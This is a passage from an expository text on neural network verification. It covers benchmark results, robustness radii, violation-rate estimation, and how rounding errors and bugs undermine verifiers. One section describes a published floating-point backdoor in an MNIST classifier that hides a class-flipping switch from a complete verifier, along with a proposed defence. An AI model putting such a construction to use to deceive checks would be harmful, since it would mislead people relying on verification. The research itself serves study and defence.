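| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.5 | 89 | 17.5 |
| Three image collections (CORA) | 180 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
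| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80 | 79 | 16.5 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 80 | 48.9 | – |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 63.3 | 55 | 18.3 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 200 | 61.5 | 55.5 | – |

These percentages depend heavily on which instances the designers chose. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed images that simple linear bounds could verify, so it's unsurprising that SuperSimple proved nothing there.

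The benchmark on certified training is an even clearer example. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Overall, 5% timed out, but the share was 14% for one network. He then selected ten questions per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. So the 63% in the table comes from a deliberately difficult selection, and the tool can answer about 95% of all such questions about these networks within 1,000 seconds each.

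No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use a sign function that jumps between −1 and 1. The tools solved instances only by finding counterexamples.

In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances under a limit of 116 seconds per instance, including those for properties on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017.

### Why the number of parameters does not predict difficulty

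Larger networks take longer to process, but four of the benchmarks show how little their size tells us about whether a proof will succeed:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 30 seconds | 100% | 10% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% | 35% |
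| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% | 83% |

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the winner proved all 18 VGG16 properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. If only one pixel can change, the input set has very few dimensions, and most ReLUs may keep the same phase across it. The time limit is also ten times as long as for ACAS Xu. So the result does not mean that tools can verify VGG16 for every perturbation of interest.

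The vision transformers are small, with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and the property allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255. But the designers had removed the easy images, and softmax and the products inside attention are hard to bound tightly. Splitting a neuron's range tightens the bounds but doesn't make them exact.

The drone controller is the smallest network in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck could prove any of its properties. These properties concern a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the drone. If this number always falls as the drone moves, the controller is stable. The verifier must prove that the number falls throughout a ring-shaped region of states, rather than in a tiny neighbourhood of one input. Many ReLUs can change phase over such a region, so the bounds are loose until the verifier has divided it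 into many parts.

The ReluSplitter benchmark separates difficulty from what the network computes. Its program takes an existing network and rewrites it so that the function stays the same but more ReLUs are unstable. We can see how this is possible with a neuron whose input z lies between 0.5 and 2. Its ReLU is always active and simply returns z. But z is also equal to

1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z),

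and both of these ReLUs are unstable. The answer to the verification question is the same as before, while a verifier now has two additional ReLUs that it may need to split.

Instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy in practice. The SAT ReLU benchmark translates 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, using a construction similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 instances.

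## Quantitative analysis: how far away errors are and how common

Quantitative methods measure either how far the nearest failure is from the inputs a system normally receives or what share of all inputs fail. Finding a counterexample doesn't establish either. The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input on which the decision changes. The violation rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution breaks the property.

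The nearest error can be close to an input (a short radius) even when errors are rare (a low rate). For example, the narrow spike from the first section can be right next to an input and still occupy less than a billionth of the input space.

A yes-or-no verifier can narrow down the radius by bisection. At one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues found the advisory stable for δ = 0.025 but not for 0.05, so the radius (in the max norm) lies between the two. Testing 0.0375 would halve that interval. But each test is a full verification problem, so a bound that takes less computation is useful.

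### The linear region around an input

A ReLU network is linear on any set of inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) uses this to bound the radius without search. Running the network once on an input x gives the pattern. While that pattern holds, each hidden neuron's z is a linear function of the network's inputs, and the region around x ends where one of these functions reaches 0.

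The straight-line distance from x to the points where w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w. Croce and his co-authors compute two distances from this formula:

- d_B is the distance to the edge of the region, the smallest value over all hidden neurons.
- d_D is the distance to the decision boundary, the smallest value over all competing classes, as if the linear formula of this region held everywhere.

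If d_D is at most d_B, the nearest change of decision lies inside the region and the radius is exactly d_D. If d_B is smaller, the formula is reliable only up to distance d_B, so the radius is at least d_B.

If the small network raises an alarm when y reaches 1.5, the input (0.5, 0.2) does not trigger it. Both ReLUs are active there, with z1 = 0.7 and z2 = 0.3, so y = 2·x1 = 1.

- z1 reaches 0 at a distance of 0.7/√2, about 0.495.
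- z2 reaches 0 at a distance of 0.3/√2, about 0.212.
- 2·x1 reaches 1.5 at a distance of 0.5/2 = 0.25.

d_B is 0.212 and d_D is 0.25, and the method certifies a radius of 0.212. At (0.7, 0.2), d_B is 0.354 and d_D is 0.05, so the radius is exactly 0.05.

Croce et al. also describe an extension that improves the first result by checking the neighbouring region. Beyond the line z2 = 0, the output is x1 + x2, which reaches 1.5 only at a distance of 0.566 from (0.5, 0.2). No third region begins within 0.495, so the radius is exactly 0.25.

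For the max norm, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the length of w. The nearest region edge is then 0.3/2 = 0.15 away from (0.5, 0.2).

### Training for larger regions

On networks with ordinary training the regions are so small that these bounds are nearly worthless. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss, the maximum margin regularizer (MMR):

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

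The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances beyond which the penalty stops. With both at 0.3, the input (0.5, 0.2) has a penalty of 0.29 for the region edge and 0.17 for the decision boundary. The distance d_D counts as negative if the network misclassifies the input, so training never pushes a decision boundary away from an input that is on the wrong side of it. In practice, training averages the penalty over several of the nearest edges and uses fewer of them as it goes on.

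Larger regions also help other verifiers, because when a region's edge is far from the input, each ReLU keeps its phase in a wide neighbourhood. In one test, a mixed-integer solver had up to 120 seconds for each of 1,000 MNIST digits. Verifying the ordinary network took almost 2,000 minutes, so nearly every image ran into the limit. Verifying the networks with MMR took between 35 and 79 minutes, and the solver settled at least 99.3% of the images.

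The next table gives results for one convolutional architecture. The robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies some input within the allowed max-norm distance. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and counting every image without a robustness proof as an error gives an upper bound.

| Training | MNIST error | MNIST robust error (δ = 0.1) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 robust error (δ = 2/255) |
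|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74–100% | 24.6% | 91–100% |
| Adversarial (on attacked images) | 0.8% | 3–100% | 27.0% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 1.3% | 4.4% | 38.9% | 46.6–48% |
| MMR | 1.7% | 6% | 34.6% | 57.5–61% |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.2% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

The row for adversarial training shows why the penalty should include the region edge. Attacks succeeded on only 3% of the digits, yet the verifiers could not prove any digit safe. When Croce and his co-authors trained a ten-layer network on German traffic signs with only the d_D part of the penalty, the average certified distance fell from 0.64 to 0.12.

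The theorem's exact case applies mainly to a few small networks. After MMR training, it gave the exact radius for 99.97% of the test images on a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. With MMR, the share was only about 11% for a similar network on pictures of clothing, 0.2% on MNIST, and close to zero for all the convolutional networks.

Where exact radii were available, they were compared with the results of a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner. On 12,596 traffic-sign images, the attack usually came close to the smallest change that alters the network's decision, but for 2,330 images its result was at least 10% too large, and in the worst case 235% too large. Using the attack's result as the radius would have overestimated the network's robustness on these images. The attack also took 16,327 seconds, almost ten times as long as the exact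 method.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. If the output at an input x is g below a threshold, no input closer than g/K to x can reach that threshold.

The small network is steepest where both ReLUs are active and y = 2·x1, so K is 2. At (0.5, 0.2) the output would have to rise by 0.5, so the certified distance is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which equals the exact radius. At (0, 0.5) the certified distance is 1/2 = 0.5, but the exact radius is about 0.707, because the network is less steep there and the bound uses the same K for every input.

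A Lipschitz constant can also turn tests into a proof. A grid on the square with a spacing of 0.25 has 81 points. The output is at most 2 at all of them, and no input is more than 0.177 from a grid point. Since the Lipschitz constant is 2, the output therefore cannot exceed 2 + 2 × 0.177, about 2.35, which proves that y stays below 2.5.

This method works poorly for larger networks because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the exact K is hard to compute. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors together gives a valid K, but it can be much larger than the exact one. If six layers can each stretch distances by 3, the product is 729, even if no input direction is stretched by 3 in all six.

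### A game over image features

In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) search for a nearby input that changes a network's decision, without looking inside the network. They start with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which marks distinctive spots in a picture and records the position, size and strength of each.

The search is a game for two players. In every round, player I picks one of the spots, and player II picks pixels around it and makes them lighter or darker by a fixed amount τ. A play ends when the class changes or the image leaves the allowed neighbourhood. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original image, so smaller changes earn higher rewards. Player II can cooperate, oppose player I or choose at random. Monte Carlo tree search plays many partly random games and spends most of its time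 on the moves that have led to high rewards so far.

With one minute per image and a cooperative player II, the game changed the class of MNIST digits by altering an average of 14.1 of 784 pixel values. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 8.5, and JSMA, an attack that ranks pixels by their influence on the output, needed 17 to 20. Both attacks use the network's weights. Wicker and colleagues also tested the winner of a public challenge for classifying traffic lights from dashboard cameras. They changed its decision by altering an average of 4.85 of 37,632 values, with a search that took 0.3 seconds per image. They also changed the decision to green for all 500 images that the network had not classified as green.

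These results are upper bounds on the radius. A guarantee that no nearer error exists requires much more. First, the search has to explore the whole game tree, which Wicker and colleagues put at around 1000²⁰ states for small images. Even then, it covers only images that differ from the original by multiples of τ. To include the images in between, they assume that the network is Lipschitz with constant K and require

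τ ≤ 2ℓ/K,

where ℓ is the smallest change in the confidence for a class between any image in that class and any image outside it.

No positive τ meets this condition if pixels can take any real value. Two images on opposite sides of a decision boundary can then be arbitrarily close, and so can their confidences, so ℓ is 0. If pixels have a finite number of levels, ℓ can be positive, but estimating it from training and test images, as Wicker and his co-authors suggest, may give too high a value. The formula also measures distance as the sum of the changes to all pixels. Even with two pixels, the centre of a grid cell is τ away from the nearest grid point, although the argument allows for only τ/2. A proof along these lines therefore needs a finer grid, and the method has so far been useful mainly as a test. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*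 (2018) extends the method with algorithms for lower bounds on the radius.

### How common violations are

To compute a violation rate, we need a distribution of inputs as well as a property. Let x1 and x2 be uniform on the square from −1 to 1, so the probability of a region is its area divided by 4. The property is that y is at most 1.

| Signs | Where y exceeds 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 > 0.5 | 3/4 |
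| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 > 1 | 1/4 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 > 1 | 1/4 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | nowhere | 0 |

The areas add up to 5/4, so the violation rate is 5/16, or about 31%.

A yes-or-no verifier can't rank candidate networks that all violate a property, but their violation rates show which one violates it least often.

### Counting violating inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) treats the inputs as a finite set, because a machine stores numbers with a limited number of digits. The violation rate is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs that meet the input condition.

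They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Their proof reuses Katz and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks, with Sälzer and Lange's correction, which forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1. Each satisfying assignment of the formula then corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying assignments. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a counter has to account for the whole input set.

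An exact counter can use any complete verifier to count the inputs that violate a property. It checks whether a box of inputs contains violating inputs, safe inputs or both. If the box contains only one kind, the counter classifies the whole box as violating or safe. If it contains both, the counter halves the box and repeats the check on each half. For one network with two inputs, each sampled in steps of 0.01, this method found 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a rate of 87.7%. But on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, the exact count took more than three hours, and with five inputs it did not finish in 24 hours.

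Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer a randomised method, CountingProVe. It halves the input set repeatedly, each time keeping one half at random, until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. After s halvings, any given violating input is still there with probability 1/2ˢ, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. A single run can be far off, for instance if most violations happened to be in the discarded halves. The method corrects for this in two steps:

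1. It divides the result by 2^β, for a small β. The average is then below the true count by that factor, and by Markov's inequality the result exceeds the true count with probability at most 1/2^β.
2. It repeats the run t times and keeps the smallest result. This exceeds the true count only if every run does, which has probability at most 1/2^(βt).

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that probability is 1/2⁷, less than 1%. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. For one ACAS Xu network and property φ2, the bounds were 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours.

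Counting scales better for binarized networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1 and whose neurons output one of two values. One can write such a network as a formula of pure true-or-false logic and count the satisfying assignments. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove that exact counting is #P-hard here too, so their tool NPAQ estimates the count. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count.

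NPAQ uses hashing to scatter the solutions at random over many buckets of roughly equal size. A SAT solver then lists the solutions in one bucket. If there are 1,024 buckets and that bucket holds 37 solutions, the estimated total is 37 × 1,024 = 37,888. This works for rare violations as well as common ones, because a formula with fewer solutions needs fewer buckets.

NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems, within 24 hours each, on 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. In a test of two kinds of adversarial training, the networks trained to resist attacks had more adversarial inputs than the network trained without it. NPAQ also counted inputs that trigger a trojan, a hidden pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. The attack's success rate over all trigger inputs could differ significantly from its rate on the test set. These counts do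 not apply to a network that has not been binarized, because binarizing it generally changes which inputs violate the property.

### Certified bounds on the rate

A certified interval for the violation rate is often sufficient, and branch and bound can compute one. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) split the inputs into boxes and compute linear bounds on each. If the bounds show that every input in a box violates the property, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the rate. If every input satisfies the property, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. It then splits the remaining boxes further, starting with the most probable.

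For the small network and the property y ≤ 1, three cuts give four boxes:

| Box | Bound on y | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.5 to 1 | at least 2·x1, so at least 1 | 1/4 | violates |
| x1 from −1 to 0, x2 from 0 to 1 | at most 1 | 1/4 | satisfies |
| x1 from −1 to 0, x2 from −1 to 0 | at most 1 | 1/4 | satisfies |
| x1 from 0 to 0.5 | on both sides of 1 | 1/4 | undecided |

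(In the first box, y equals 1 only on the edge x1 = 0.5, which has probability 0.) The rate therefore lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Its true value is 5/16, and cutting the undecided box further can make the interval as narrow as we like.

Boetius and his co-authors tested the method on property φ2, which most of the ACAS Xu networks violate. The table compares their method with an exact counter and ε-ProVe, whose upper bound is correct with 99.9% confidence.

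| Network | Certified after 10 seconds | Certified after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | ε-ProVe's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 4.52% (57 s) |

In two of the three cases, a certified upper bound computed within ten seconds was tighter than ε-ProVe's bound, which took about a minute and is only probably correct. All the certified bounds were computed on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

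The method can combine several probabilities. For example, one common definition of fairness requires the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group. Suppose the certified ranges are 42–44% for the disadvantaged group and 50–52% for the advantaged group. The ratio is then at least 0.42/0.52, or about 0.81, so the network is proved fair by this definition even though neither rate is known exactly.

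To find the method's limits, Boetius and his co-authors trained networks to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The fairness check took less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but did not finish in an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion possible inputs. With four variables, the check took about as long for a network of 10 neurons as for one of 10,000, although the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple functions.

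The number of inputs limits the method because it splits only inputs. Splitting a ReLU would cut a box of inputs at an angle, and calculating the probability of each resulting piece takes a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues also don't account for rounding errors in the probabilities, which they leave for future work.

Preimage approximation can use such slanted pieces. The preimage of an output condition is the set of all inputs that meet it, and its volume gives the rate under a uniform distribution. On the small network, the lower expression y ≥ 2·x1 implies that y exceeds 1 wherever x1 > 0.5, a strip with probability 1/4. Other slopes for the lower lines give y ≥ x1 + x2 and y ≥ x1 − x2, which add the triangles x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > 1. The three pieces together cover exactly the set of violations, which has probability 5/16.

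*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes a method of this kind for sets that lie inside the preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extend it to sets that enclose the preimage, so the true volume lies between the two computed volumes. Their method splits on both inputs and neurons, choosing the slopes and splits that improve the volume fastest. The user can stop it at any time and still have valid bounds.

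### Estimating the rate by sampling

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate p is to draw n inputs at random, run the network on each, and take the share p̂ that break the property. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error ε:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2·n·ε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(40) / (2·ε²).

With ε = 0.01, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 samples after rounding up. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so that many samples are enough for both the small network and an image classifier with millions of neurons. The method only requires running the network, so it works with any activation functions.

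Testers often need to know only whether the rate is below some limit, which can take far fewer samples. If the limit is 10% and the true rate is around 50%, an estimate that is off by 0.2 still leads to the right conclusion, and the formula gives a sample size of 47. Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, a tester can start with a small sample and draw more if the result is too close to the limit. The total chance of error across all the stages must then stay within 5%.

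*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduces PROVERO, a sampling tool that answers this kind of yes-or-no question. Its tests covered 36,971 images and 38 networks with between 3,000 and 50 million hidden units. In a comparison with the verifier ERAN over 11 perturbation sizes, PROVERO gave a high-confidence answer in over 95% of cases. Whenever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also answered yes. But a yes from PROVERO does not imply that ERAN could prove robustness, because it means only that violations are probably rarer than the limit, not that there are none.

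### Rare violations

For a system that makes millions of decisions, an error of 0.01 is far too coarse. Reducing ε to one in a million would raise the number of samples from Hoeffding's inequality to about 1.8 trillion. If no violation turns up at all, a more direct calculation gives a much smaller number. With a violation rate of p, the chance that n independent samples all satisfy the property is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

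n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p.

To support a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million samples without a failure. If one of them fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million samples in total, with no second failure. The same formula gives the most that SobolBox's answers in VNN-COMP could establish. Finding no violation among n random inputs supports a violation rate below 3/n, but showing that the rate is zero would require a proof.

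Estimating the rate of a rare error takes more samples than showing that the rate is small. Estimating a rate p to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/p samples, or 384 million for a rate of one in a million.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies a technique called multilevel splitting to this problem. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose we want the probability that the small network's output exceeds 1.99. We can go there in stages:

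- y exceeds 1 with probability 0.3125.
- Among those inputs, y exceeds 1.9 with probability 0.082.
- Among those, y exceeds 1.99 with probability 0.098.

Multiplying the fractions of inputs that pass each stage gives 0.0025. Each fraction is large enough to estimate from a modest sample, and six stages that each keep a tenth of the inputs give a probability of one in a million. To get samples for the next stage, the method copies the inputs that passed the current one and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy below the current level.

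These samples are no longer independent, so the simple formulas above don't apply. The method also works only if the output slopes towards the violations. If the output is flat except for a narrow spike, there are no intermediate levels to guide the search, and it will probably miss the spike, as plain sampling would.

### The choice of distribution

A violation rate depends on the input distribution as well as the network. We found a rate of 5/16 for inputs spread evenly over the whole square. If x1 is never negative, the rate doubles to 5/8. If both inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, it is 0. Uniform distributions are convenient for counting, but an image with uniformly random pixels is grey noise, and uniformly distributed ACAS Xu inputs don't match the mix of encounters in real airspace. Baluta and colleagues note that their counts weight all inputs equally and leave other weightings to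 future work.

A more serious objection is that attackers don't draw inputs at random and need only one violating input, however improbable. For example, a linear classifier might have 3,072 inputs with weights of +1 or −1, and an image's score might be 320·δ away from a change of decision. An attacker can change the decision by shifting every input by 0.104·δ in the worst direction. If each input instead varies at random by up to δ, nearly ten times as much, most of the shifts cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality the decision changes with a probability below one in ten million. Three million random samples would probably show no failure. A low violation rate therefore offers little protection against attackers, and the relevant result for security is the robustness radius or a proof that no violation exists.

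Many faults come from sensor noise, dirt on a lens or unusual weather rather than from an attacker searching for the worst input. Engineers usually claim that a system works with high probability, and Baluta and her co-authors argue that such claims require counting the inputs that cause errors. Any network that makes occasional errors can be expected to have a few adversarial inputs, so their existence is weak evidence of how it will perform in ordinary use.

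The assumed distribution does not have to be exactly right. If no input is more than five times as likely in reality as in the assumed distribution, the real violation rate is at most five times the computed one. The certified upper bound of 0.29% for ACAS Xu network 4,9 would then become 1.45%. No such factor exists for an attacker, who puts all the probability on one input.

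## How far a verifier's answer can be trusted

Soundness is a property of the algorithm on paper, but the program that implements it rounds numbers and may contain bugs. The network it checks also rounds numbers, often in a different way. Even a flawless proof covers only the property someone specified, which may not be the one they cared about.

### Rounding

Most of the methods so far treat inputs, weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds halves up, and we give the small network the input (1, 0.0052):

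- z1 = 1.0052, which rounds to 1.01
- z2 = 0.9948, which rounds to 0.995
- y = 1.01 + 0.995 = 2.005, which rounds to 2.01

We proved earlier that y never exceeds 2. The proof is correct for real numbers, but this computer rounds its arithmetic, and the network returns 2.01. The property that y is at most 2.5 leaves enough margin for such rounding errors.

Real networks usually work with about 7 or 16 digits, so each error is far smaller, but a large network performs millions of operations and the errors add up. The order of the operations also affects the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding 2020 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 10²⁰ is stored with too few digits for adding 2020 to change it. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 2020 gives 2020. Software that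 runs networks picks an order that suits the processor, so the same network can return slightly different outputs on two machines.

### False proofs about ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can make a proof false for a network that nobody has tampered with. They trained one classifier on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into a mixed-integer program. Their attack has three steps:

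1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just declares the network robust there. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make it answer "not robust".
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the allowed neighbourhood that comes closest to changing the decision.
3. Shift small patches of this image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until the running network changes its decision.

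They took 32 images from each collection and ran the networks with five common implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the neighbourhood that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. Each implementation had at least eight such cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, had the most, with 32.

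Jia and Rinard searched for images at the edge of robustness, so their result does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. Rounding errors of this size would not change the verifier's answer for an image with a comfortable margin, but someone who can choose a system's inputs can choose images at the edge.

Looser methods have some accidental protection. CROWN, which computes linear bounds, proved robustness at 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but at none of the darkened ones, because the slack in its bounds was larger than the remaining margin. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN when they chose the network's weights themselves. CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single layer, whose rounding errors differ from those of a network that runs layer by layer.

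### Networks built to deceive

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. The network of Zombori and colleagues contains a neuron that computes

ReLU(ω·b − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. The value b comes from another neuron and is 1 for inputs up to 0.5 and smaller beyond that. For inputs up to 0.5 the formula gives 1, and just beyond 0.5 it drops to 0, so the neuron acts as a switch between two classes. The running network adds the 1 last and gets the right value. A solver that combines the 1 with ω first loses it, gets 0, and concludes that the switch is always off.

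The attackers cannot control the order in which a commercial solver works, but they didn't need to. MIPVerify failed with all three solvers they tried, on 500 variants of the network and 17 values of ω for each.

They then built the switch into an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds 1 to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. With δ = 0.1, the neighbourhood of every image contains altered copies that trigger it, and the correct robust error was therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

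A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network. Spreading a factor of 2⁵⁴ over 20 layers reduces the typical weight to about 6.5, and all three solvers still gave wrong answers on this version in more than 90% of the trials.

Zombori and colleagues propose defending against this attack by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge terms then no longer cancel, and they leave a remainder far larger than 1. About half the time this leaves the switch permanently off, which removes the backdoor. Otherwise the switch still works, and the verifier can detect it. In one such network, it found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The defence takes little computation, but it addresses only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

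A verifier that makes no rounding errors can still be wrong about the deployed network, because the network makes them. Suppose an attacker picks a very large number ω and designs the network to misbehave only when the sum of ω, −ω and 1 is 0. In real arithmetic the sum is always 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the malicious behaviour never occurs. But a machine that adds the numbers in the wrong order gets 0, which triggers the behaviour. The same network file can therefore behave well on two machines and flip its classes on a third.

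### Bugs

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug that produces false proofs is hard to notice. When a tool reports a proof of a property that no other tool can prove or refute, the result cannot be checked against another tool's. This happened at VNN-COMP in 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, and the proofs only later turned out to be unsound.

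Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made test cases whose answers they knew in advance. (This is a different Zhou from the first author of *Clip-and-Verify*.) They chose random inputs and, for half of them, planted a counterexample near the edge of the allowed box around the input. They then trained each network with a two-part loss. The first part makes the network misclassify the planted points, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make them easy to find. The second part makes it resist attacks everywhere else. The two parts conflict, and defending against a new attack tended to undo the defence against earlier ones, so they trained on attacks from up to 300 recent rounds at once.

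The counterexamples must be hidden because a verifier that finds one in its initial attack never runs the code under test. Zhou and colleagues therefore discarded every case that strong attacks could solve. One of these attacks used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks, 206 remained. On two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

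They tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per question:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs for networks with average pooling (when splitting ReLUs). Both use the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. When the assumption failed, the library gave no warning and computed wrong bounds. Its developers have since fixed this.
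- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 10 for a network with tanh and 19 for vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, though neither supported the vision transformers.

The first result also weakens the usual check of comparing tools with each other, because two tools that share a library can agree on a false proof. Passing the benchmark isn't evidence that a tool is sound in general, because the benchmark tests only the kinds of layers and networks it contains. The SAT ReLU benchmark adds 100 more questions with known answers, half of them satisfiable.

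A verifier can also give a wrong answer because it parses the specification incorrectly. Until 2026 the competition's specification format had no well-defined syntax, and according to Ladner and colleagues every tool had its own parser, which accepted slightly different input from the others. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

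### Which counterexamples count

Running the network on a counterexample should settle a dispute between tools, but in 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine and not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly on their own machine, and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues report how many answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample in the regular track:

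| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

All 433 additional errors were answers of "holds" that became wrong when the organisers accepted more counterexamples. Most came from SobolBox, whose answers are not proofs, but a millionth was enough to turn answers from four other tools into errors.

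A tolerance changes the property being checked. A verifier can prove that the small network's output never exceeds 2 on the square. If the organisers let inputs leave the square by a millionth, the input (1.000001, 0) produces 2.000002 and counts as a counterexample. This counterexample applies only to the relaxed property, so the scoring penalises a tool whose proof of the original property is correct.

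The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs altogether. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and sort the results as follows:

| Input condition | Output of the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| met exactly | breaks the property exactly | full points, and tools that answered "holds" receive a penalty |
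| met exactly | breaks the property only if we allow an error of 0.0001 | full points, but no penalty for other tools |
| not met | any | incorrect |

The middle row exists because a mathematically valid counterexample close to the boundary may fall just on the wrong side of it in the reference run. The row also allows two tools to contradict each other and both receive full points.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so when a counterexample is extremely close to the boundary, the verdict still depends on the chosen program and machine. Fixing the program and machine makes the verdict reproducible, but it may still be wrong for other machines. The rule also does not check a "holds" answer when no tool finds a counterexample.

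### Safer arithmetic

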